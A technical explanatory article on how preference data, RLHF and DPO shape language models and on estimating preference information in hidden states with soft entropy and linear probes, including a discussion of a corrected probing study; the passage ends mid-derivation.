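# Preference information in language model representations and what it predicts about behaviour after post-training

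## Preference data, post-training and the question of what a model retains

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. After training one on a large body of writing, developers usually train it further on comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Preference information is the statistical dependence between those picks and the activations the model computes as it processes the answers. A model contains preference information if its activations differ systematically between picked and rejected answers.

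Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, include preference information in a wider account of training as lossy compression. On their account, a language model keeps the information in its training text that serves its objective and loses the rest, much as an MP3 file leaves out frequencies that listeners cannot hear. The first and longest stage of training sets the broad form of the compression, and later stages edit the information it contains. They also found that models with more preference information do better on a set of standard benchmarks. Whether this result is evidence of how well a model will serve its users depends largely on what the choices in the preference data record and what behaviour the benchmarks test.

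### Hidden states and next-token prediction

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are Transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes one vector, often several thousand numbers long, for every token. These vectors are called hidden states, or representations. Each layer computes a token's vector from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it, so the vector carries information about the preceding text. The model uses a token's last-layer vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

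Pre-training adjusts the network's weights so as to raise the probability of the tokens that actually follow. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a text as a product over its tokens:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product. This objective contains no term for whether an answer is good or bad, but much of what raters care about still helps the model predict text, because a rude reply continues differently from a polite one and a numbered list continues differently from a paragraph.

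### What a preference label records

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies surface features, such as length and list formatting, that can sway the models developers use in place of human raters. It illustrates them with answers to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One answer reads, "Exercise benefits include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood." Another gives the same three benefits as a numbered list. Suppose a rater picks the list. The dataset then holds a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the list marked as chosen and the sentence marked as rejected, but it does not hold the rater's reason. The rater may have found the list easier to scan, taken its layout as a sign of care, or clicked without reading either answer.

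A pick like this one would be fairly typical. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection, a common source of training data for open reward models, and found that when only one of the two answers had list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. But in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) estimate that 18% of the annotators behind Community Alignment, a large dataset, lean towards paragraphs over lists, unlike the majority. The label on the exercise pair therefore reflects the rater as much as the answers.

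*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what human ratings of model outputs measure. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of outputs from 1 to 5, and a separate group marked ten kinds of error in the same outputs. Six of the ten lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and distortions of the source text lowered it much less. Hosking and colleagues then instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with careful annotations they made themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive, so an answer could be rated higher because it sounded confident.

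Those outputs came from models that have long been superseded. Newer evidence covers far more data and is less uniform. Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a dense vector into a few features that people can read, on the differences between paired answers in seven datasets. They then estimated how much each feature shifts an answer's chance of winning when length is equal. Direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting won across datasets, but most other preferences varied by dataset. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, a refusal lowered the win rate by 31 points. Flippant jokes raised the win rate there and on Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. Movva and colleagues point out that these are correlations. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers,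 so their results don't show how well labels track correctness.

Some preference labels clearly track correctness. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers use when a question has no right answer, but datasets used in practice also include questions that have one. Conklin and colleagues drew their preference pairs from Tulu, an open post-training collection, and note that its labels also favour more relevant and more correct answers. In the pipeline that *Tulu 3* (2024) describes, GPT-4o rates four answers to each prompt for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating becomes the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer becomes the rejected one. These preferences are therefore a model's judgements against a rubric that people wrote, and such judgements have biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted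 a reward model to judgements that the model Gemma made under a written constitution discouraging sycophancy, and the fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive.

Two of the best-known biases in preference data, towards longer answers and towards answers that agree with the user, look smaller in the raw labels than their reputation suggests. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to score how far each answer in three datasets agreed with the user. The share of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed more exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (LMArena's earlier name) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and ties were the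 most common outcome in all three. These averages hide some larger effects. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

Small biases in preference labels still matter because training can amplify them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers. Labels can also reflect inattention. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public voting site for language models, warns that users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully.

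### From labels to a trained model

Post-training is all training after pre-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue next-token training on examples of good answers. For the exercise question, this would raise the probability of one well-written reply, without using a rejected reply for contrast.

Preference optimisation brings in the pairs. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model, a network that gives an answer y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y). The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to picks:

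P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Fitting a reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. Developers often start from the fine-tuned language model and add one linear layer that turns its final hidden state into a number, so the reward model computes its score from a representation. The reward model can also favour surface features that people do not. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answer pairs to exaggerate one surface feature at a time. On these pairs, the features correlated weakly and negatively with human picks (−0.12 on average) and positively with the reward model's picks (+0.36).

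Reinforcement learning then changes the language model, written π, so that its own answers score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x))

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model before any preference optimisation. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the model's own answers, and it grows as the two models drift apart. The number β controls how strongly this drift is penalised. The penalty keeps the model to the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it discourages collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

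The objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model writes only the two exercise answers, the sentence with probability 0.8 and the list with probability 0.2, and suppose the list gets reward 1 and the sentence 0. With β = 1, the list's weight is 0.2 × e ≈ 0.54 and the sentence's is 0.8, so the list's probability rises to about 0.40. With β = 0.5 it rises to 0.65, and with β = 0.1 to more than 0.999. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. In the ideal case, preference optimisation therefore reweights what the reference model could already write. The formula covers only output probabilities and doesn't specify how much the hidden states have to change to produce them.

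Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward through the two models:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to that prompt. What remains, β log(π / π_ref), is the implicit reward. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs, with y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one:

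L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − β log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)))]

At the start, π equals π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. In the β = 1 solution above, the list has an implicit reward of about 0.70 and the sentence about −0.30. The difference is 1, which equals the gap in reward, and the loss on the pair falls to 0.31. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can fall while both answers become less probable, provided the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The loss also doesn't distinguish among the reasons an answer was chosen, so anything that regularly separates chosen from rejected answers, including list markers, can lower it.

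### Measuring information about a label

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Y with outcome probabilities p(y), it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. Draw one of the two exercise answers at random and ask whether the rater chose it. Each outcome has probability ½, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The mutual information between Y and an observation Z is the amount by which Z reduces that uncertainty on average:

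I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Let Z be whether the answer is a list. Z would carry one full bit of information about the preference label if raters always chose lists, and none if they chose at random. In the Skywork sample, they chose lists 65.5% of the time. Even with that strong a preference, 0.93 bits of uncertainty about the label remain, so Z carries only about 0.07 bits.

Mutual information is much harder to estimate for a hidden state, which has thousands of dimensions, than for a single yes-or-no fact. Conklin and colleagues use the symmetry of mutual information to start from the representations rather than the preference labels. They estimate the entropy of the representations over a fixed set of answers, then subtract the average entropy within the chosen and rejected groups. The same calculation measures how much a model retains of language in general when the preference label is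 replaced with the input text or the text that follows.

### Containing, using and behaving

A high estimate of this kind shows that the representation contains preference information, because it differs between chosen and rejected answers, but not that the model uses that information. Even a model never trained on preference pairs has to represent whether it is inside a numbered list, or it could not reliably put "3" after "2". Its hidden states would therefore separate the two exercise answers, and a probe, a small classifier trained on frozen hidden states, could detect the difference. Conklin and colleagues rightly describe probing as evidence that information is present. To show that the model uses the information, an experimenter has to alter it and check whether the output changes.

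A model can use preference information without behaving as people prefer. For example, it could rely so heavily on its representation of formatting that it puts everything into lists, even letters of condolence. Conversely, a model may please its users through a quality that its measured preference information misses entirely. As Movva and colleagues observe, a dataset can measure a preference only along dimensions on which its paired answers differ. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the labels carry no information about politeness.

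The word "preference" has two senses that are easily confused. Preference labels record what raters think of answers. Researchers also give models choices of their own, such as between two tasks, and speak of a model's preferences when its replies form a pattern. A model could predict human picks well and show no stable pattern in its own choices. A model that judges answers is acting as a rater, though its verdicts may differ from those of human raters. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models acting as judges favoured the more sycophantic version of an answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time.

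### Ranking answers, writing answers and passing exams

Some preference tests, such as RewardBench 2, supply the answers. The model, or a reward model built from it, scores them, and the tester counts how often the answer marked as better gets the highest score. When Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes, it scored 8.9% on the benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. The model had learned the voters' preferences well, but the benchmark marked different answers as right. After the researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 pairs in which voters had tended to favour unsafe content over a refusal, the score rose to 46.2%.

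Other tests have someone judge what the model writes, as LMArena's voters do, so the results depend on the judges as well as the model. When Movva and colleagues recomputed LMArena's ratings with the same sort of reversal, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A model can also rank two responses correctly and still write the worse one more often. In the worked example with β = 1, the implicit reward correctly ranks the list above the sentence, but the model still writes the sentence about 60% of the time.

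The benchmarks in Conklin and colleagues' comparison measure competence, and none of them has raters compare two answers. MMLU-Pro and GPQA pose multiple-choice questions that require expert knowledge and reasoning, BBH collects hard reasoning tasks, MATH Level 5 consists of competition problems, and MuSR requires inferences from long stories such as murder mysteries. IFEval is the closest to a preference test because it checks whether a model follows instructions, but it scores answers by rules, such as counting words or looking for keywords. A correlation between preference information and these scores therefore links a property of the representations to competence. It is evidence about preferred behaviour only to the extent that raters reward competence, and the Tulu labels partly reflect competence.

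## Estimating preference information across a whole model

Entropy is calculated from the probability of each possible outcome, but two tokens in different texts almost never have exactly the same hidden state. To compute the mutual information between hidden states and preference labels, researchers first have to sort the hidden states into a limited number of categories, and the result depends on how they sort them.

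Differential entropy, a version of entropy for continuous variables, needs no categories. But it can be negative, and it changes when the vectors are rescaled. Doubling every number in a 4,096-dimensional vector raises its differential entropy by 4,096 bits, although the vector carries the same information. Earlier studies of small networks therefore divided the range of each coordinate into bins. For OLMo2 32B, an open model with 64 layers and 5,120-dimensional hidden states, using 50 bins would require holding about 8.4 billion numbers in memory for a single 512-token text. Clustering the vectors takes less memory, but the clustering algorithm has to finish at every layer before counting can start.

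Conklin and colleagues instead used soft entropy, which needs only one pass of the text through the model. Conklin (2025) introduced this estimator in the doctoral thesis *Information Structure in Mappings*.

### From vectors to a distribution over directions

Soft entropy sorts vectors by the direction in which they point. It starts from n reference directions, which are random points on the unit sphere (the set of all vectors of length 1) in as many dimensions as the hidden states have. Conklin and colleagues use n = 100 and write the directions w₁ to w₁₀₀. For each token at each layer, one divides the hidden state z by its length and takes its dot product with every reference direction. Between vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A softmax then turns the 100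 cosines into positive weights that sum to one:

aᵢ(z) = exp(cos(z, wᵢ) / ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, wⱼ) / ε)

The softmax spreads each vector's weight across the directions, whereas ordinary binning would give all of it to the nearest one. A vector midway between two directions therefore counts equally towards both, and moving a vector slightly changes its weights only slightly. The temperature ε controls how widely the weight spreads.

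Averaging the weights over all N tokens in the dataset gives one distribution for layer l:

p_l = (1/N) Σₜ a(z_{l,t})

The entropy of this distribution, H(p_l), reaches its maximum, log 100, when the vectors point evenly in all directions, and it falls as they crowd into a narrow cone. Dividing by log n puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging over the L layers gives a single figure for the model:

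𝓗(Z) = (1/L) Σ_l H(p_l) / log n

Subtracting the weighted average of the same figure within each label's group of tokens gives the information about a label X:

I(X; Z) = 𝓗(Z) − Σₓ P(x) 𝓗(Z | X = x)

Suppose one of the 100 directions is drawn at random for each token, with the token's weights as the probabilities. At each layer, the formula gives the mutual information between the label and the direction drawn, in units of log n. The draw depends only on the hidden state, so it can't carry more information about the label than the hidden state does. Given enough data, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the hidden state's information about the label.

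Averaging over layers simplifies further, because the result describes a typical layer and omits any information available only from several layers together. If only one of 32 layers separated chosen from rejected answers, the model's score would be 1/32 of what it would be if all 32 separated them equally well.

### Setting the temperature

In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a vector and a random direction typically has a size of about 1/√d, which is 0.031 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.014 for 5,120. At a fixed temperature, a wider model would therefore get more even weights simply because its cosines are smaller. Conklin's thesis used 50 directions and a fixed temperature of ε = 0.01, which multiplies the cosines by 100.

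Conklin and colleagues set the temperature separately for each width. Their procedure treats each hidden state as the centre of a small bump on the sphere. The bump is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the sphere's counterpart of a bell curve, and it gets narrower as ε falls. They measure how far one bump departs from an even spread over the sphere, as a KL divergence, and choose ε so that this divergence equals log n. That is also the largest departure from evenness that n categories can register, since it is the value for a distribution with all its weight on one direction. A whole collection of hidden states, each smoothed into a bump, can't depart further from evenness than a single bump does, so the range of the estimator matches the range of what it estimates. In high dimensions the answer is approximately

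ε ≈ 1 / √(2 d ln n)

For 4,096 dimensions and 100 directions, the temperature ε is about 0.005. Dividing the typical cosine, 1/√d, by ε gives √(2 ln 100), or about 3.0, for any width d. At this temperature, the few directions nearest to a token usually receive most of its weight.

The main evidence that soft entropy tracks true entropy comes from the thesis, which predates the change of temperature. Conklin drew samples from random normal distributions in 16 to 256 dimensions, because their differential entropy has an exact formula, and converted the soft-entropy estimates to the same scale. Across 1,000 of these distributions, binning tended to underestimate the entropy and clustering to overestimate it. Soft entropy had a small error and did best when there were only 100 samples, though clustering was slightly more accurate in higher dimensions.

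The thesis calls this a sanity check, which seems right. Language models' hidden states have thousands of dimensions and probably form many clusters, and a mixture of clusters has no exact entropy formula to test the estimator against. Conklin and colleagues later wrote that the estimator converges to a distribution's true entropy, which is a stronger claim than these tests support.

### Complexity, expressivity and the information plane

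The formula works for any token label. Complexity is the information hidden states carry about the model's input, and expressivity is the information they carry about the text the model has to predict. The information plane plots complexity on the horizontal axis and expressivity on the vertical, with each model as a point.

Conklin's essay for general readers, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, places familiar kinds of compression on this plane. A lossless copy has the most of both quantities. A good lossy copy is less complex but keeps the information its purpose requires, while a poor one can be as complex as the lossless copy and still lack some of that information.

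In principle, a language model's input at any point is all the text before it, and its output is all the text after it. The output extends beyond the next token because training computes predictions at every position at once, and later positions draw on the current hidden state. Errors in predicting later tokens therefore also adjust how the model computes that state. But nearly every long context occurs only once in a dataset, which makes it impossible to estimate an entropy for each. Conklin and colleagues therefore label tokens by short windows of text, called n-grams.

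If each word in "Exercise benefits include better heart health" is one token, the hidden state at "better" has the input label "better" and the output label "heart" at the token level. At the bigram level, its labels are "include better" and "heart health". At the trigram and quadgram levels, each label contains three and four tokens respectively. The measurement uses the same hidden state at every level, and longer labels only sort the hidden states into finer groups.

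Finer groups need more data. If a quadgram occurs once, its group contains one hidden state, and the group's entropy is just the spread of that one token's weights. This entropy is lower than it would be with more examples, which inflates the information estimate. Conklin and colleagues found that token, bigram and trigram estimates began to settle by about 5,000 samples of text, while quadgram estimates stayed noisy. Preference labels have only two values, each covering many tokens, so this problem hardly affects them.

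The summary measure is a ratio:

optimality = expressivity / complexity = I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

A model with an optimality of 0.8 has 0.8 bits of information about the coming text for every bit about the preceding text.

### Why the bound is a straight line

Calling this ratio "optimality" assumes a limit against which to judge it. The limit comes from the information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000. In this theory, the best representation minimises

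I(X; Z) − γ I(Y; Z)

where γ sets how much expressivity is worth relative to complexity. Varying γ traces out a frontier, which gives the highest expressivity that any representation could reach at each level of complexity.

Computing the frontier means finding an ideal encoder for an entire language. Conklin and colleagues tried this with an iterative algorithm and 300,000 sentences from C4, a broad crawl of web text. The algorithm converged for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens but began to fail beyond that, so they used a simpler bound, the straight line on which expressivity equals complexity.

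The line follows from the data processing inequality, which states that a representation computed from an input can't contain more information about the output than it does about the input. The line stops applying once the representation contains everything the input reveals about the output. For the largest vocabulary they could handle, this happened at about 0.7 on their normalised scale. No open model had a token complexity above 0.15, so they use only the line as the bound.

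The true frontier can lie below the line even far from that ceiling, and Conklin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the line is generally a looser bound. For example, if the input is a fair coin flip and the output matches it 90% of the time, a representation that copies the input has a complexity of 1 bit and an expressivity of about 0.53 bits. Noisier representations can get slightly more expressivity per bit of complexity, but never more than 0.64 bits. Every representation on the true frontier therefore has an optimality between 0.53 and 0.64, and would look wasteful against a standard of 1. Language is uncertain in the same way, since the word "better" doesn't determine the next one, so a model with an optimality well below 1 may already be as well compressed as possible.

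The short windows also violate a condition of the data processing inequality, which requires X to be everything from which the model computed the hidden state. At the token level, X is only the current token, while the hidden state also reflects earlier text. After "the United States of", a hidden state could lose the information that the current word is "of" and keep the prediction "America". If that happened often enough, expressivity could exceed complexity without any error in the estimates. Some quadgram estimates do lie above the line, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to sparse data and to the models being close to the line. The ratio is still useful for comparing models measured in the same way, but its distance from 1 is hard to interpret.

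### Preference information as a distance between two averages

To measure preference information, one labels each token by whether it comes from a chosen or a rejected answer. At a given layer, let c be the average distribution over directions for the chosen tokens and r the average for the rejected ones. When the two labels are equally frequent, the overall average is m = (c + r) / 2, and the information in bits is

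I = H(m) − ½ H(c) − ½ H(r)

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between c and r. It is zero when the two averages are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap, in which case the direction always determines the label.

Conklin's thesis used the same divergence to measure how far different groups of tokens occupy separate regions, dividing it by the entropy of the labels so that perfect separation scored 1. Conklin and colleagues instead divide by log n, as they do for complexity and expressivity. With n = 100, log₂ n is about 6.64, so even perfect separation of chosen from rejected tokens would score about 0.15 (1 / 6.64). A score of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.066 bits out of a possible 1.

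Suppose there were only four reference directions and one layer, with these averages:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, c | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.846 |
| Rejected, r | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.971 |
| Overall, m | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.926 |

The mean of the chosen and rejected entropies is 1.909 bits. Subtracting it from 1.926 leaves about 0.017 bits of preference information. With four directions the normalising constant is log₂ 4 = 2, so the normalised figure is about 0.009.

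Someone guessing the label from one direction drawn from these distributions would be right at most 55% of the time. That figure is for a single token, and an answer may have hundreds. If the tokens were independent draws, 300 of them would be enough to identify the label more than 99% of the time, but real tokens in an answer are far from independent. The averages would also be the same whether every chosen answer leaned slightly towards direction 1 or a minority leaned heavily. For these reasons, one can't convert preference information into the share of answers that a classifier would label correctly.

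### What the averages leave out

Conklin and colleagues estimate preference information from 10,000 samples of the Tulu preference data, with at most 512 tokens of context. They do not say whether they average hidden states over the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's. This could make a large difference, because hidden states do not depend on later text. The prompt's hidden states are therefore the same whichever answer follows, and including them adds identical data to both groups.

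Suppose half of all tokens in the four-direction example came from prompts, with an average distribution of (0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15). The chosen average would become (0.375, 0.30, 0.20, 0.125) and the rejected one (0.325, 0.30, 0.20, 0.175). The gap between them would halve, but the preference information would fall to about a quarter, from 0.017 bits to 0.004. All the models process the same texts, so the dilution should affect them in broadly similar ways, but it makes the absolute values hard to interpret. A long prompt could also leave little room for either answer within 512 tokens.

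Averaging also dilutes differences that occupy only a small part of an answer. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may match for 300 tokens and differ in the final number. Because the Tulu labels partly track correctness, those few tokens could determine which answer is labelled as preferred but would barely change the averages.

The calculation also ignores how answers were paired, because it compares all chosen answers with all rejected answers rather than the two answers to each prompt. Suppose raters always choose lists for practical questions and paragraphs for condolence letters. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the pooled averages for chosen and rejected answers could be identical. Preference information would then be zero even though raters chose every answer by its format. DPO compares the two answers to each prompt, so it can train a model on this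 pattern.

Dividing each hidden state by its length removes any difference in length between the vectors of chosen and rejected answers. Conklin and colleagues justify this partly by noting that using distances instead of angles would require an extra step to find the range of the vectors. They also cite research suggesting that vector length in language models mostly encodes word frequency. If so, removing length may discard little information about preferences, though neither reason rules out a preference signal in the lengths.

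Even the information about direction is incomplete. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 100 reference directions span at most 100 dimensions, and a difference perpendicular to all of them would not change the estimate. Random directions are almost never exactly perpendicular to a given difference, so most differences change the estimate, but the change can be small.

Averaging over tokens also removes the order of the hidden states. Each hidden state retains some information about order, but shuffling them after they are computed would not change the estimate. Longer answers have more influence on the averages because they contain more tokens.

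### The dispute over information estimates

Researchers have disputed earlier findings from estimates of this kind. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that neural networks learn in two phases. Hidden states first gain information about the output, then lose irrelevant information about the input. This second phase, called compression, should help the network generalise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks in 2017. According to Conklin and colleagues' summary of later work, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) showed that compression can result from the type of non-linearity (the function each unit applies to its summed inputs), and Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) showed that generalisation does not always require compression.

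Part of the difficulty is that a deterministic network always computes the same hidden state from the same input. If different inputs also produce different hidden states, however close together, then the exact hidden state identifies the input. The true mutual information between the two therefore equals the entropy of the inputs and stays constant throughout training. An estimate can then change only because it groups nearby vectors into the same bin. For example, if a unit's output levels off at 1, more of its outputs crowd just below 1 as its weights grow during training, and they land in the same bin. The estimated information falls, although the outputs still differ in later decimal places.

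The same reasoning applies to preference labels. Once the two answers in a pair diverge, their hidden states almost always differ, so in a fixed dataset the exact hidden state identifies the answer and its label. By that standard, nearly every model has close to the full 1 bit of preference information, even those not trained on preferences. Preference information can distinguish between models only because soft entropy is coarse. It measures how far apart the chosen and rejected groups are relative to the width of the bump, which the temperature sets.

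Conklin and colleagues present their figures as estimates for a particular sample of text, not as the true entropy of a model's hidden states. The estimates are useful for comparison as long as the sample stays the same, so objections to the absolute values mostly don't apply. But comparing models also requires the measurement to be equally coarse for each one, which using the same text doesn't guarantee.

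The temperature calibration corrects for differences in the number of dimensions, but not for differences in how tightly models' vectors cluster around a common direction. Adding the same very large vector to every hidden state in a layer destroys no information, since one could subtract it again, and a linear classifier could still separate the two groups as well as before. But the hidden states would then all point in almost the same direction, so their distributions over the 100 directions would become almost identical and the estimated preference information would fall towards zero. A gap in preference information between two models could therefore reflect this clustering as well as a difference in how they represent preferred answers.

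Conklin and colleagues' robustness checks support a different use of the estimator, which is tracking a model through pre-training. In OLMo2 7B, they found the same two-phase pattern with 50 directions as with 100, although 50 gave slightly higher values. The pattern also held when they replaced C4 with text from Tulu or from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, although both gave higher values than C4. When they weighted all labels equally instead of by frequency, the pattern remained in all three model sizes they tried.

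All of these checks concern complexity and expressivity, and Conklin and colleagues report none of them for preference information. Shuffling the chosen and rejected labels and repeating the calculation would show how large a value chance alone can produce. Redrawing the 100 directions would show how much the difference between two models depends on the draw.

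## Reading preferences from hidden states with probes

Researchers train a probe on some labelled pairs and count how often it picks the preferred answer in the remaining pairs. This measures how often the model's hidden states reveal the preferred answer, which soft entropy doesn't show.

### Why two linear probes give the same kind of ranking

A linear probe scores an answer from a single vector h, usually the hidden state of the answer's last token or the average of the hidden states over its tokens. The probe multiplies each coordinate of h by the matching weight in a vector w and adds up the results to get the score w · h.

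One can train the weights on the difference between the vectors of two answers, A and B:

P(A is chosen) = σ(w · (h_A − h_B))

Alternatively, one can train the probe on one answer at a time to label it as chosen or rejected, with a constant b that sets the threshold:

P(answer is chosen) = σ(w · h + b)

To rank a pair with this single-answer probe, one subtracts one score from the other, and the constant cancels:

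(w · h_A + b) − (w · h_B + b) = w · (h_A − h_B)

This has the same form as the difference probe's score. Both probes score each answer and pick the one with the higher score, so each can produce any ranking the other can.

A probe trained on single answers and one trained on differences can still end up with different weights. Suppose a probe scores the exercise list 5.2 and the exercise sentence 4.9, and scores two answers to a legal question 1.1 and 0.7, with the chosen answer scoring higher in each pair. Subtracting the scores ranks both pairs correctly, but no threshold labels all four answers correctly, because the rejected exercise answer scores far above the chosen legal one. Only training on single answers penalises this.

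The difference probe is also the Bradley–Terry model with w · h as the reward, so it amounts to a reward model with only its last layer trained. It can't represent a circular preference, in which people pick A over B, B over C and C over A, because no three numbers can be ordered that way.

### Probe accuracy and usable information

Mutual information counts every statistical dependence between the hidden states and the label, however hard it is to extract. A probe finds only what a classifier of its type can learn from the examples available. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this distinction precise by defining information relative to a set V of permitted predictors. Let f(Y | Z) be the probability that a predictor f gives to the correct label Y after seeing Z. Then

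H_V(Y | Z) = the lowest value of E[−log₂ f(Y | Z)] for any f in V

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest expected log loss for predictors in V that ignore Z. The usable information, I_V, is how much this lowest loss falls when the predictors can use Z. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, I_V measures what a linear probe could extract from Z given unlimited training data.

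Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with intercepted messages. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does, but someone who can't break the code can use almost none of it. Decryption creates usable information, although by the data processing inequality it can't increase the mutual information. A network's layers can likewise make a preference easier to read without adding anything that wasn't in the text.

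Restricting the predictors also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove limits on the error of an estimate from a finite sample if the set of predictors is simple enough. Estimates of mutual information in high dimensions have no comparably practical guarantee.

Two probes with the same accuracy can supply different amounts of usable information, because usable information also depends on how confident each prediction is. A probe that picks the right answer in 61.5% of pairs, with equal confidence every time, supplies about 0.04 bits per pair. A probe that is certain and correct on 23% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest has the same accuracy but supplies 0.23 bits per pair. The main studies of preference probes report accuracy or a similar score, not bits.

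A probe can also detect differences that soft entropy misses, because its direction is trained to fit the labels rather than drawn at random. A large vector common to all hidden states can hide a difference from soft entropy, but it cancels in h_A − h_B.

### A corrected measurement on Ouro-2.6B

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) measured how well probes can read human preferences from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The current version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces two earlier versions whose errors were much larger than those a revision usually corrects.

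The labels come from HH-RLHF, where the two texts in a pair differ only in the assistant's final reply. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the last 384 tokens of each text, trained on 32,000 pairs and tested on 8,000 others. The table gives the results for hidden states from the last of the four passes and, for comparison, for some simple rules.

| Method | Preferred reply picked |
|---|---|
| Longer reply | 51.8% |
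| Reply whose hidden-state vector is longer | 52.9% |
| Regression on differences in reply and vector length | 52.9% |
| Linear probe trained on single replies | 60.8% |
| Linear probe trained on differences | 61.5% |
| Nonlinear network scoring each reply separately | 64.9% |
| Nonlinear network reading both replies together | 65.6% |

The two linear probes score within 0.7 points of each other, a gap that Kirin could not distinguish from zero. Labelling replies one at a time is harder, and the single-reply probe labelled only 54.9% of them correctly.

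The nonlinear network that scores each reply separately beat the difference probe by 3.3 points. About one point of that gain came from using hidden states compressed to 512 dimensions, on which a linear probe reached 62.5%, and the rest came from the network itself. Because a reply's vector also contains information about the request, a nonlinear network can learn, for instance, that a list helps after a practical question but hurts in a letter of condolence.

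Only the network that reads both replies together could represent a circular preference. It led the network that scores each reply separately by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.4. Kirin had decided beforehand to count a lead as real only if the whole interval lay above zero, and so considers it unresolved whether this lead is real. Two secondary comparisons showed no lead.

The difference probe beat the regression on length by 8.6 points, so reply length alone can't explain its accuracy. The probe could still rely partly on length, or on other surface features such as lists. Kirin acknowledges that measuring how much it relies on length would require pairs of replies matched for length.

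### How the withdrawn figures arose

The first version of the paper reported 95.2% for a 4.7-million-parameter network that compared two replies and 84.5% for a linear probe, but each figure was the result of a different mistake.

The 95.2% came from the order of the replies. During training, the preferred reply appeared first or second at random, but in the test it always came first. When Kirin reran the test on all 8,552 test pairs, the network scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In 75.8% of pairs, it picked the first reply in both orders.

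Let s(A, B) be the network's score when A comes first, with a positive score meaning that it picks A. For a chosen reply c and a rejected reply r, the score splits into two parts:

content = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

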